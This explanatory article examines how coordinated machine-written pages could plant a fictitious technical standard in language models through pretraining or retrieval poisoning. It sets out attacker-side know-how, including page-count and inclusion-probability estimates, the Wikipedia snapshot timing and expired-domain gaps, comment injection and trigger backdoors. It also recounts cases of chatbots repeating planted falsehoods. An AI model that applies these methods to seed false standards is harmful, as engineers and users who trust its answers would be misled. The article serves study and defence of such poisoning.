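# How coordinated synthetic documents can implant a fictitious technical standard in a language model

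## What it means to plant a fictitious standard

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of their facts from text that developers collect from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to put a falsehood where a future model will learn it. Computer scientists call this data poisoning. Most of their experiments plant a behaviour, such as producing gibberish in response to a secret phrase, or alter a well-known fact, such as changing the capital of France to Berlin. A technical standard is a document that sets a rule for engineers, such as how to write a date, and its authority comes from the organisation that issued it. No published experiment appears to have planted a fictitious one, so any account of how this would work has to extrapolate from similar cases, such as bixonimania, an invented disease that chatbots repeated as if it were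 real.

Suppose someone makes up a standard for the timestamps in log files, the records that programs keep of what they do and when. Call it Standard X, and the organisation that supposedly issued it Body B. (Both names are placeholders, because a believable false name could end up in a training corpus.) The inventor publishes many machine-written pages, including an overview of the standard, a forum thread where one engineer helps another comply with it, and a paper that cites both. These pages form a coordinated set, meaning documents by one author that agree with and cite one another but seem to come from many authors. A year later, an engineer who has never heard of Standard X asks a chatbot, "Which timestamp format must my logs use?" The chatbot replies that logs must follow Standard X, issued by Body B.

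The true answer depends on the system. Many systems send their logs by syslog, a protocol for passing event messages between machines, which Gerhards specified in *The Syslog Protocol* (2009). According to the software firm One Identity's manual for its own syslog program, the protocol's timestamp derives from RFC 3339, which builds on ISO 8601, the international standard for dates and times. A timestamp in this format looks like 2006-06-13T15:58:00.123+01:00.

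### How a web page becomes an answer

A developer starts by assembling a training corpus, the text from which the model will learn, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely next time. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for one large model. No step checks whether a sentence is true. If enough pages continue "log timestamps must follow" with "Standard X", that continuation becomes more probable, just as "Paris" does after "the capital of France is".

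A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it. They tune it on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The data is small and curated, and it mostly changes how the model responds, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Nobody checks the model's facts one by one, and if none of the sample answers concerns log timestamps, none of them will contradict Standard X.

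Post-training can still weaken what a model picked up earlier, and experiments differ on how much. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on text of which 0.1% was planted, including claims that California is larger than Texas. The models still leaned towards the planted answers after two rounds of post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences between rival brands in smaller models. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the shift remained in a model of 65 million parameters, but under 15% remained in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so how much of Standard X they would retain is unknown.

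Many chatbots also use retrieval. When a question arrives, the system searches for pages and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. This doesn't change the model itself, and NIST points out that operators can use retrieval to update a system's knowledge without retraining it. A planted page can therefore distort answers as soon as a search finds it, but only until the page disappears. A model keeps what it learned in pretraining even after every planted page has gone offline.

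### Poisoning and what resembles it

Knowledge poisoning means putting false text where a model will learn or read it, so that the model states the falsehood as fact. The term can be confusing because it covers both training and retrieval. NIST lists *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024), which uses it for attacks on retrieval, and distinguishes the two routes by whether the attacker controls part of the training data or the pages a system reads when answering a question. An operator who finds a false page behind a retrieved answer can block that page, but blocking a page does not remove a falsehood the model has already learned.

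A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is present. Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested were backdoors. Without the trigger, the models they poisoned to produce gibberish wrote as normally as clean ones, so ordinary testing could easily miss the tampering. Standard X has no trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) treat such cases as a separate class, in which false content enters during training and later questions contain no cue to activate it. Anyone who asks about log timestamps can get the false answer, which makes it easier to notice than a backdoor, provided that someone who knows the field asks.

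Hallucination is the hardest of these to tell from poisoning, because the output can be identical. A hallucinating model produces a plausible falsehood that nobody planted, and *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) lists fabricated references among the typical forms. A model trained on thousands of sentences about organisations issuing numbered standards can generate a similar sentence about a standard that no page has ever mentioned. Although a model can repeat its own inventions, planted details are likely to be more consistent, with the same number and issuer each time, because they appear in the training text. Searching for the pages provides better evidence. If descriptions of Standard X are older than the model, poisoning becomes the more likely explanation.

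### What kind of fact a standard is

A technical standard exists only because an organisation issued it, whereas the length of the Nile doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the official definition: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Checking whether Standard X exists therefore means checking whether Body B approved it.

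That approval leaves a trail. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which looks after the Internet's protocols, works under rules from 1996 that it has amended many times. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft meant to replace those rules, describe the steps:

- An author posts an Internet-Draft. It has no formal status, and it expires if nobody changes it for six months.
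- Interested people debate it in open meetings and on public mailing lists.
- A steering group, the IESG, decides whether it becomes a Proposed Standard. The text then appears under its own number in a series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs.
- If the specification later proves itself in use, the IESG can raise it to Internet Standard, and it gets a further number in a subseries called STD.

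The RFC Editor publishes the series and keeps the full list. Its record for Gerhards's syslog document gives the number (5424), the date (March 2009), the status (Proposed Standard), the document it replaced and a link to known errors. The status matters as much as the number, because many RFCs are only experimental or informational. RFC 9920, for example, which covers how the RFC Editor function is run, carries a notice that it is not a standards-track specification.

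Standards routinely cite other standards, which helps the inventor of Standard X. The draft by Salz and Bradner lets a specification incorporate material from other documents by reference. *Date and Time on the Internet* (RFC 3339; Klyne and Newman, 2002) presents its format as a profile of ISO 8601, meaning a narrower selection from it, and takes several definitions from other documents. So a dozen pages that all refer to Standard X and to one another look like ordinary engineering literature. The usual form of a reference (issuer, number, date, what it replaces) is also easy to imitate.

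The inventor also benefits because nobody writes pages denying a standard they have never heard of. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) covers the opposite case, where planted text competes with a fact the model already has. Poisoning ratios of 50% to 100% flipped more than 55% of the answers from true to false. An outsider would struggle to reach such a ratio on a subject that many people write about. But the planted documents are the only ones about Standard X, so the inventor starts at 100% if the ratio that matters is the share of text on that subject. This advantage applies to the claim that Body B issued Standard X. The claim that logs must follow the standard is harder to establish because it competes with everything in the corpus about syslog and ISO 8601.

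The engineer, like anyone else, can check the claim in one known place. If Body B is a real organisation, the inventor cannot change its registry, the official list of what it has issued, by planting pages elsewhere. Such a record can settle a question quickly. For example, LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, has an article called *BCP 9* on the IETF's rules for making standards. The article names Scott Bradner and John Klensin as the authors and treats BCP 9 as identical to a single document, RFC 2026. The official record for RFC 2026 lists Bradner as its only author, and the RFC Editor's list places several other RFCs under BCP 9 as well. The check works whether the model invented these details or learned them from a bad page.

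### What the inventor can and cannot do

In their threat model, Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the web only as any visitor or site owner can. The attacker does not know which pages the developer's crawler will fetch and has no access to the developer's data, code, machines or model weights. After publishing a page about Standard X, the attacker can only wait, because the crawler still has to fetch the page, the extraction software has to keep the relevant text, and the developer's filters have to let it through.

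Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can place documents in the corpus, up to a fixed budget. The attacker cannot control the order in which the model is trained on them, does not know the model's design and cannot influence post-training. The results therefore concern what planted text does once it is in the corpus, and leave open whether it would get there.

Ordinary web users mostly cannot attack the later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says such attacks require access they do not have. NIST is less categorical, because developers sometimes collect fine-tuning data and ratings from large numbers of people, who could include an attacker. Planting Standard X does not depend on contributing such data or ratings.

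The pages take little effort to write. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that malicious authors can use language models to produce the false content at scale, and that a model in training still learns from repetitive or obviously fabricated text that a human reader would tire of. However, the real incidents that NIST describes involve Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from whatever users sent them. None involves a language model that learned a falsehood in pretraining, and NIST regards poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world.

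### What a false standard could do

A fictitious standard could do damage because people follow standards without re-deriving them. Klyne and Newman define a timestamp as an unambiguous representation of some instant in time. If Standard X required engineers to leave out the offset from universal time (the "+01:00" in the example above), logs from offices in different time zones would no longer line up, and investigators would struggle to reconstruct the order of events after a break-in. A rule on encryption or passwords could do more harm. NIST already lists insecure code suggestions among the possible results of poisoning. The motive could also be commercial, since Standard X might require a format that only one company's product can write. Zhang and colleagues note that companies have a financial interest in making chatbots recommend their products, and a requirement sells a product more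 effectively than a recommendation does. The requirement could also spread beyond the chat, since one line in a contract ("logs shall conform to Standard X") incorporates the whole invented document.

All this assumes that the falsehood comes up when nobody asks for it by name, as in the engineer's question. Some evidence suggests it can. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, then prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers came from prompts that didn't mention arson. The false posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a large share that an outsider could hardly match across a whole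 pretraining corpus.

It is less certain that a model that gives the false answer would also apply it in engineering work. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models wrong capital cities and had a fixed program choose a city from the models' yes-or-no answers. When asked directly, the models preferred the planted capital at least 95.8% of the time. But the program picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models that had learned the true capitals. Other mistakes also increased. With Gemma-2-9B, for example, correct choices fell by 26.4 points while planted ones rose by 10.3. So a coding assistant that names Standard X when asked might write timestamps that follow Standard X, ISO 8601, or neither.

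## Invented facts that chatbots have repeated

A chatbot that gives a false answer may have learned the falsehood in training or read it on a web page just before answering. The wording of the answer rarely shows which, but the time since the claim was published often does. A chatbot can retrieve a false claim as soon as it is online, but it can repeat one learned in training only after the developer releases the new model. Ron Stoner, a security blogger who tested retrieval, puts that delay at months or years. So if a chatbot repeats a claim within days of its publication, it almost certainly retrieved it. After a year or more, either route is possible.

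### Repeated within a day

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes Germain's account. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

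The chatbots searched the web and answered from the one article they found. This was not training-data poisoning, despite the title of Schneier's post, because no developer collects text, trains a model and releases it within a day. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* (2026) points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, which makes it easy for a single page to dominate. Germain did the same with an article on traffic officers who hula-hoop. The host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* typed in the query during the interview and got an AI Overview that named two of Germain's invented officers.

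Retrieval can pick up a correction just as fast. Less than four hours after Schneier's post appeared, a reader pasted in an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that called Germain's article deliberately fake and mentioned the post. But corrections can also help the false page. After Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her in first place, a chatbot still named Germain. He told Scientific American this was likely because his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while saying it was untrue, and a few blog posts had pushed his page up the search rankings. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

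### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to follow an invented word from the web into language models' answers through training rather than search. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she knew how heavily the models depend on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Her invented word was bixonimania, the name of a supposed condition in which blue light from screens causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. Her team posted about it on the blogging site Medium in mid-March 2024. They then put two papers, dated 26 April and 6 May, on a preprint server, where researchers share studies before peer review.

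Nobody who read the papers could have taken them seriously. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university is in a city that doesn't exist. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*. One paper states outright that it is made up and that its 50 participants do not exist. (Whether a model in training learns from such disclaimers is something that other experiments have tested.)

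Several chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. The first such answers date to April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 feature in Nature. Copilot, Microsoft Bing's chatbot, called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. The search chatbot Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* (2026). The chatbot could have taken that number from a planted page or made it up. Some of the questions asked only about eyelid discolouration from blue light, without mentioning bixonimania.

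By the end of April, the blog posts were about six weeks old and the first paper was at most four days old. That was too soon for a new model to have been trained on them, so the April answers most likely came from retrieval. The blog posts probably influenced those answers more than the papers did, even though Osmanovic Thunström had invented a university and a researcher because she thought models rank such sources highly. She had expected the posts to be too few to have any effect. It is harder to tell where later answers came from. Smithsonian magazine describes ChatGPT as still suggesting bixonimania in 2025, by which time the pages had been online long enough for a model to have learned from them.

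Osmanovic Thunström also noticed that bixonimania was never the first suggestion. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and it named the invented disease only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen. The same might be true of Standard X. An engineer who asks a general question about log timestamps would probably hear about ISO 8601 first. The chatbot would be more likely to mention Standard X later, once the engineer had explained why the usual formats would not work.

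### A source that cites itself

Stoner used two web pages to plant a false claim. He chose 6 Nimmt!, a card game from 1994 that has no world championship as far as he knows, and claimed to have won the title in Munich in January 2025. He registered a website for about $12 and put a press release on it. Then he added a paragraph about his victory to the game's Wikipedia article, citing the press release. When he asked several chatbots who the world champion was, they named him.

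The Wikipedia paragraph cites a press release that agrees with it, so the two appear to confirm each other, but Stoner wrote both. In this circular citation, the website hosting the press release serves as Wikipedia's reference and gains credibility from being cited there. Neither page mentions their shared author, so a language model that retrieves both treats them as independent sources, as a hurried reader would. A coordinated set for Standard X would work the same way, but with more documents citing one another.

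Training is harder to rule out by timing here than in Germain's case. Stoner's paragraph had been on Wikipedia since early 2025, and he published his account in 2026, so a model trained in between could have learned the claim. Retrieval is still the simpler explanation, because he asked chatbots that search the web and chose a subject with, by his estimate, about ten meaningful sources. Asking the same models with web search off would have distinguished training from retrieval, but he reports no such test. He expects, but has not shown, that future models will learn the championship claim in training, since almost every large training corpus includes Wikipedia.

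The paragraph stayed on Wikipedia for more than a year, then disappeared within minutes of Stoner's confession. This suggests that a false claim with a footnote can last in a little-read article until somebody has a reason to check it.

### One comment on a busy page

Germain and Stoner both picked subjects that hardly anyone writes about. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested popular ones, including restaurants, antivirus software and investments, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations from what it finds. The Cornell researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available agents and found that, despite the many searches, the same few pages kept turning up. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing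 products. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. An attacker who adds a sentence to one of these recurring pages can therefore reach many users without knowing what they will ask.

The researchers considered it unethical to post false text on the live web, so their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added a short promotion for something that doesn't exist. In the simplest version, they added as few as 13 words to the snippet of a single page. The altered page reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. When it did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. For example, a report on Mexican food in Austin recommended a fictitious restaurant and cited a Reddit thread as its source. When the researchers gave the agents complete Reddit threads, in which the planted text made up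 at most 4% of the words, the rate was still 30–53%.

No report mentioned an invented name unless the altered page had reached the agent. The overall chance of a mention is therefore a product:

P(mention) = P(page reaches the agent) × P(mention, given that it does)

If a page reaches the agent in 60% of runs and 40% of those reports repeat the claim, 24% of all reports will contain it. The agent would rarely reach a new page about Standard X at first, because no search would yet rank it highly. A comment on a well-known thread about log formats would share that thread's search ranking.

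This is the firmest evidence for the retrieval route, because the researchers changed only what the agents read, not the models. However, they could not run the full attack on the research agents from OpenAI and Google without publishing the false text, although they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's reports pointed to user-written pages. They also mostly targeted recommendations. An agent can add a sixth restaurant to a list of five good ones, but a report that says logs must follow ISO 8601 would contradict itself if it also required Standard X. Success also varied by subject. On 460 questions about dietary supplements, one altered page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

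In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* (2026), Zhang says that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. If so, a model that retrieves Body B's registry alongside a comment about Standard X could still give the wrong answer. His co-author Triedman adds that these systems in effect leave Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors, most of whom are volunteers, to judge sources. A Reddit spokesperson replied that the company has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years. After the study attracted publicity, the moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that it was a target and changed its rules.

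### The Pravda network

The examples above were all tests. The largest alleged campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In a report included in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, citing the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Few people read them. The Decoder found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for chatbots, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

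Two audits in the spring of 2025 tried to measure whether the Pravda network had influenced chatbots, and their results differed widely. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Working from Manchester and Bern, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, each 32 times in total. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, according to their study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. The chatbots linked to a Pravda site in 34 answers, but only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

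Part of the gap comes from what each audit counted. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for treating answers that mentioned a false story to debunk it the same as answers that endorsed it. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it relied on obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The two audits also tested different chatbots, and including a single model could change the result considerably. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, compared with 3.8% for Copilot. Without NewsGuard's full method, outsiders cannot work out how much each difference contributed.

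The choice of questions matters most for Standard X. Alyukov and colleagues asked three kinds:

| Questions | Answers | Answers linking to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on broad claims that the press had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| 5 matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Their explanation is the data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever else exists. On this view, Pravda's millions of articles have little effect on stories that newspapers have covered, and they surface only when a user asks about a detail nobody else has written about. Data voids can also be filled. In November 2025, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally retried two of NewsGuard's questions, and ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

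Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation. That is reasonable for Pravda, which translates everything in bulk and does not seem to target gaps, but the two explanations are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. Standard X would sit in a data void because the planted documents would be the only ones about it, and fact-checkers are unlikely to have debunked it. The study by Alyukov and colleagues is therefore reassuring about an engineer who asks which timestamp format to use, but worrying about one who has seen the name in a contract and asks what Standard X requires.

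### What the models may have learned

News coverage often describes these cases as attacks on training data. Meduza's headline does, but the sentence Meduza quotes from NewsGuard's report is about infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote that report, now defines LLM grooming by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". Neither audit could show that Pravda's articles had changed a model, because both examined only the answers of finished chatbots. A link to a Pravda page proves that the system fetched the page, but an answer without a link could come from training data or retrieval.

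A researcher could test this more directly by questioning a model with its web search switched off, or by comparing a model trained before the false pages appeared with a similar one trained afterwards. If the developer has published its training corpus, the researcher could also search it for those pages. None of the experiments with hot dogs, card games or eyelids included such a comparison.

The closest thing to a test happened by accident about a month after the Nature feature, when Anirban Mahapatra, who wrote the Hindustan Times column, asked ChatGPT about bixonimania. ChatGPT replied that it did not recognise the term and suggested that it might be a typo, niche slang or a joke. Mahapatra takes this as a sign that the system had improved, but it may be that ChatGPT had never learned the term. A web search at that point would have turned up articles about the hoax, so ChatGPT was probably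 answering from its training, which would mean it had learned neither the disease nor the hoax. Two blog posts and two papers may have been too few, and controlled experiments would be needed to find out how many pages are enough. One answer from one model is weak evidence, and OpenAI could have changed how ChatGPT handled the word.

Publicity also makes these experiments hard to follow up. Once newspapers have written about an invented disease, pages that call it a hoax soon outnumber those that present it as real, and a model trained on both may well learn that it is a hoax. There would be no such pages about a fictitious standard that nobody had exposed, so the known cases are a poor guide to how long models would keep repeating it.

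### From an answer into the literature

A falsehood that a chatbot retrieves from the web can later enter training data if someone reads it in the chatbot's answer and repeats it on their own page, which a crawler then collects. Lawfare describes a similar cycle in political disinformation, in which AI systems that scrape and summarise the web reinforce a story that has already spread across fringe sites.

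Bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. It found that patients who spent more time in front of screens had more severe discolouration. In discussing this result, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and cited one of the fake preprints. The invented disease fitted a real finding, which may be why it did not stand out to the researchers or the reviewers.

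How they found the preprint is unclear. They may have found it through an ordinary search and never read past the abstract, or a chatbot may have supplied the reference. The second explanation is at least plausible because many researchers use chatbots. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment on false references in mental health research, cites a survey in which nearly 70% of scientists in that field reported using ChatGPT for research tasks.

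Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease look more real to language models, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. She did not test this, but the citation did leave out the preprint's warnings. The preprint stated that it was made up and included clues such as the Starship Enterprise and the lying loser. The sentence in Cureus gave just the claim and a reference number, so a model or person reading only that sentence would have no reason to doubt it.

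Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and only after Nature had contacted the journal. The editor said the staff no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. Corpora that developers assembled in the meantime could already contain the sentence, and the retraction does not remove it from them.

Standard X could re-enter the corpus in more ways than an invented disease, because engineers record which standards they comply with. An engineer who got the name from a chatbot might put it in a project's documentation, and a software company might then advertise support for it in case customers ask. Both would be acting honestly and have no connection to the inventor, so an investigator who removed every page in the coordinated set would leave their pages in place.

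## How many planted pages it takes

A few blog posts and two papers were enough to get bixonimania into chatbots' answers, most likely because the chatbots could search for them. Teaching a model a falsehood through its training data should take more pages. The inventor has to publish about n/p pages, where n is the number of planted documents that must be in the training corpus before a model learns the claim, and p, the inclusion probability, is the chance that a planted page ends up in the corpus. If n is 250 and one page in ten gets into the corpus, that comes to about 2,500 pages.

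Nobody appears to have measured p or n for a technical standard. The most detailed estimate of p is for comments on other people's websites. In the largest experiments on n, the planted text was gibberish.

### Getting into the corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), an early study of inclusion, described two gaps in the way developers collect text. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and every developer who uses one downloads the pages afresh. Some of the listed domains expire over time, and anyone can buy one and put new text at the old address. The list will still point there, because most publishers leave these lists unchanged for years. The other gap is in the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers often train on. The snapshot software goes through the articles in a predictable, documented order,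 so someone who works out when it will reach an article can edit the text just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit soon afterwards, but the snapshot keeps it.

Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Zhang and colleagues applied that figure to OLMo, an open language model that drew 4.3% of its pretraining data from Wikipedia, so an attacker could have tampered with up to 0.27% of the corpus. Other corpora are less exposed. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open corpus, although a share of documents is not strictly comparable with a share of data.

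Both gaps involve addresses that an attacker already knows developers will use. Most of the pages about Standard X would be new, and nobody can be sure that a crawler will visit them. Graf and colleagues studied a case somewhere in between, in which an attacker leaves comments on ordinary web pages without knowing which of them a developer will collect. They split the inclusion probability into three factors:

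P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The researchers estimated each factor from stored copies of web pages, so they never posted anything on a live site:

- P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page takes comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
- P(captured) is the chance that a comment is still there after software has reduced the page to plain text. They replaced real comments with planted ones of about 38 words, and 71.9% came through.
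- P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters, for which they used those of Dolma 3. Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through. Language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder and a quality filter 47.1% of what was left, which makes 5.5% overall.

Multiplying 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.0013. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus would therefore need about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013).

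That number is easy to misread. An attempt here means a page drawn at random from the crawl, and more than 96% of those pages have no comments. Counting only the pages that do have them, the figure falls to about 6,300. But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the researchers could not measure how many planted comments a spam filter or a moderator would have deleted. Commercial developers also use crawlers and filters of their own, which may let through more or less than Dolma 3's. (They could lower the figure by stripping out comments before they filter, as Graf and colleagues suggest.)

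The estimate does not cover the inventor's own websites, forum threads and preprints, which would make up most of the coordinated set for Standard X. On the inventor's own site the first factor is 1, because no one else has to approve the text. Extraction should also go better, because extraction software is designed to keep a page's main text. The effect of the filters is harder to predict. They evaluate whole pages, so whether a short comment passes depends mostly on the rest of the page. The filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its natural comments. A page about Standard X would be judged on its own text. If a crawler found every such page and the filters passed 5.5% of them, the inventor would need about 4,500 pages to get 250 documents through. Both assumptions are guesses, and the one about the crawler is optimistic, because a crawler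 may never find a new site that few others link to.

Text that visitors can see on a page may still never reach a corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Advertising networks load their material through scripts, which Common Crawl does not run. When the researchers opened 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but the advertisers' words still didn't appear in the text of the page. An inventor could therefore buy thousands of advertisements for Standard X without adding any text to a corpus collected this way.

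Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes most strange-looking text. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters, planted gibberish survived in only 1.2% of them, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. A sentence saying that log timestamps must follow Standard X would probably survive about as often as the brand claims, because it is ordinary English with a clear meaning. At that rate, rewriting the whole corpus would raise the number of attempts the inventor needs from 190,000 to about 290,000, a modest obstacle for someone who automates the work.

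### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. At 0.1%, the share that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, an attacker has to supply a billion tokens for every trillion the developer collects. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would take more work to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

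The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after an earlier study of how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions. Each planted document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, counts 24 configurations and 72 models, because the team repeated each configuration three times to allow for chance.

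The team measured success by prompting each model with 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of its outputs. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible effect on the attack.

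One explanation is that more clean text dilutes the planted documents, but a larger model learns more from each document, so the two effects roughly cancel out. It probably also helps that the trigger appears only in the planted documents, so the extra clean text contains nothing that contradicts what the model learned about it.

The result held when the researchers changed the behaviour and the stage of training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on their share of the text. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same switch in more than 80% of tests after training on between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the curve the researchers fitted to these fine-tuning results, the required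 number grows with log log n, where n is now the size of the training set, so a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changes it. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points.

They did not show that such a backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and their small test suggests it might not. After they fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter model on German questions with English answers, the planted switch to German almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of this kind cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. But these examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer could write similar ones against Standard X only after finding out about it.

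### From a trigger to a standard

The number 250 may not apply to Standard X. The argument for applying it is that a model learns a rare trigger from a near-constant number of documents, however large the corpus is, and the name of an invented standard is just as rare because nobody else has used it. If this holds, a few hundred documents should teach the standard to a model of any size, and an inventor would not need to plant more as corpora grow.

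The near-constant number of planted pages is well supported, but only within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as their largest model. Its smaller version has 8 billion parameters, so it was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 40 for their models. If the number stays constant because larger models learn faster, it may not stay constant when developers add training text without making the model larger.

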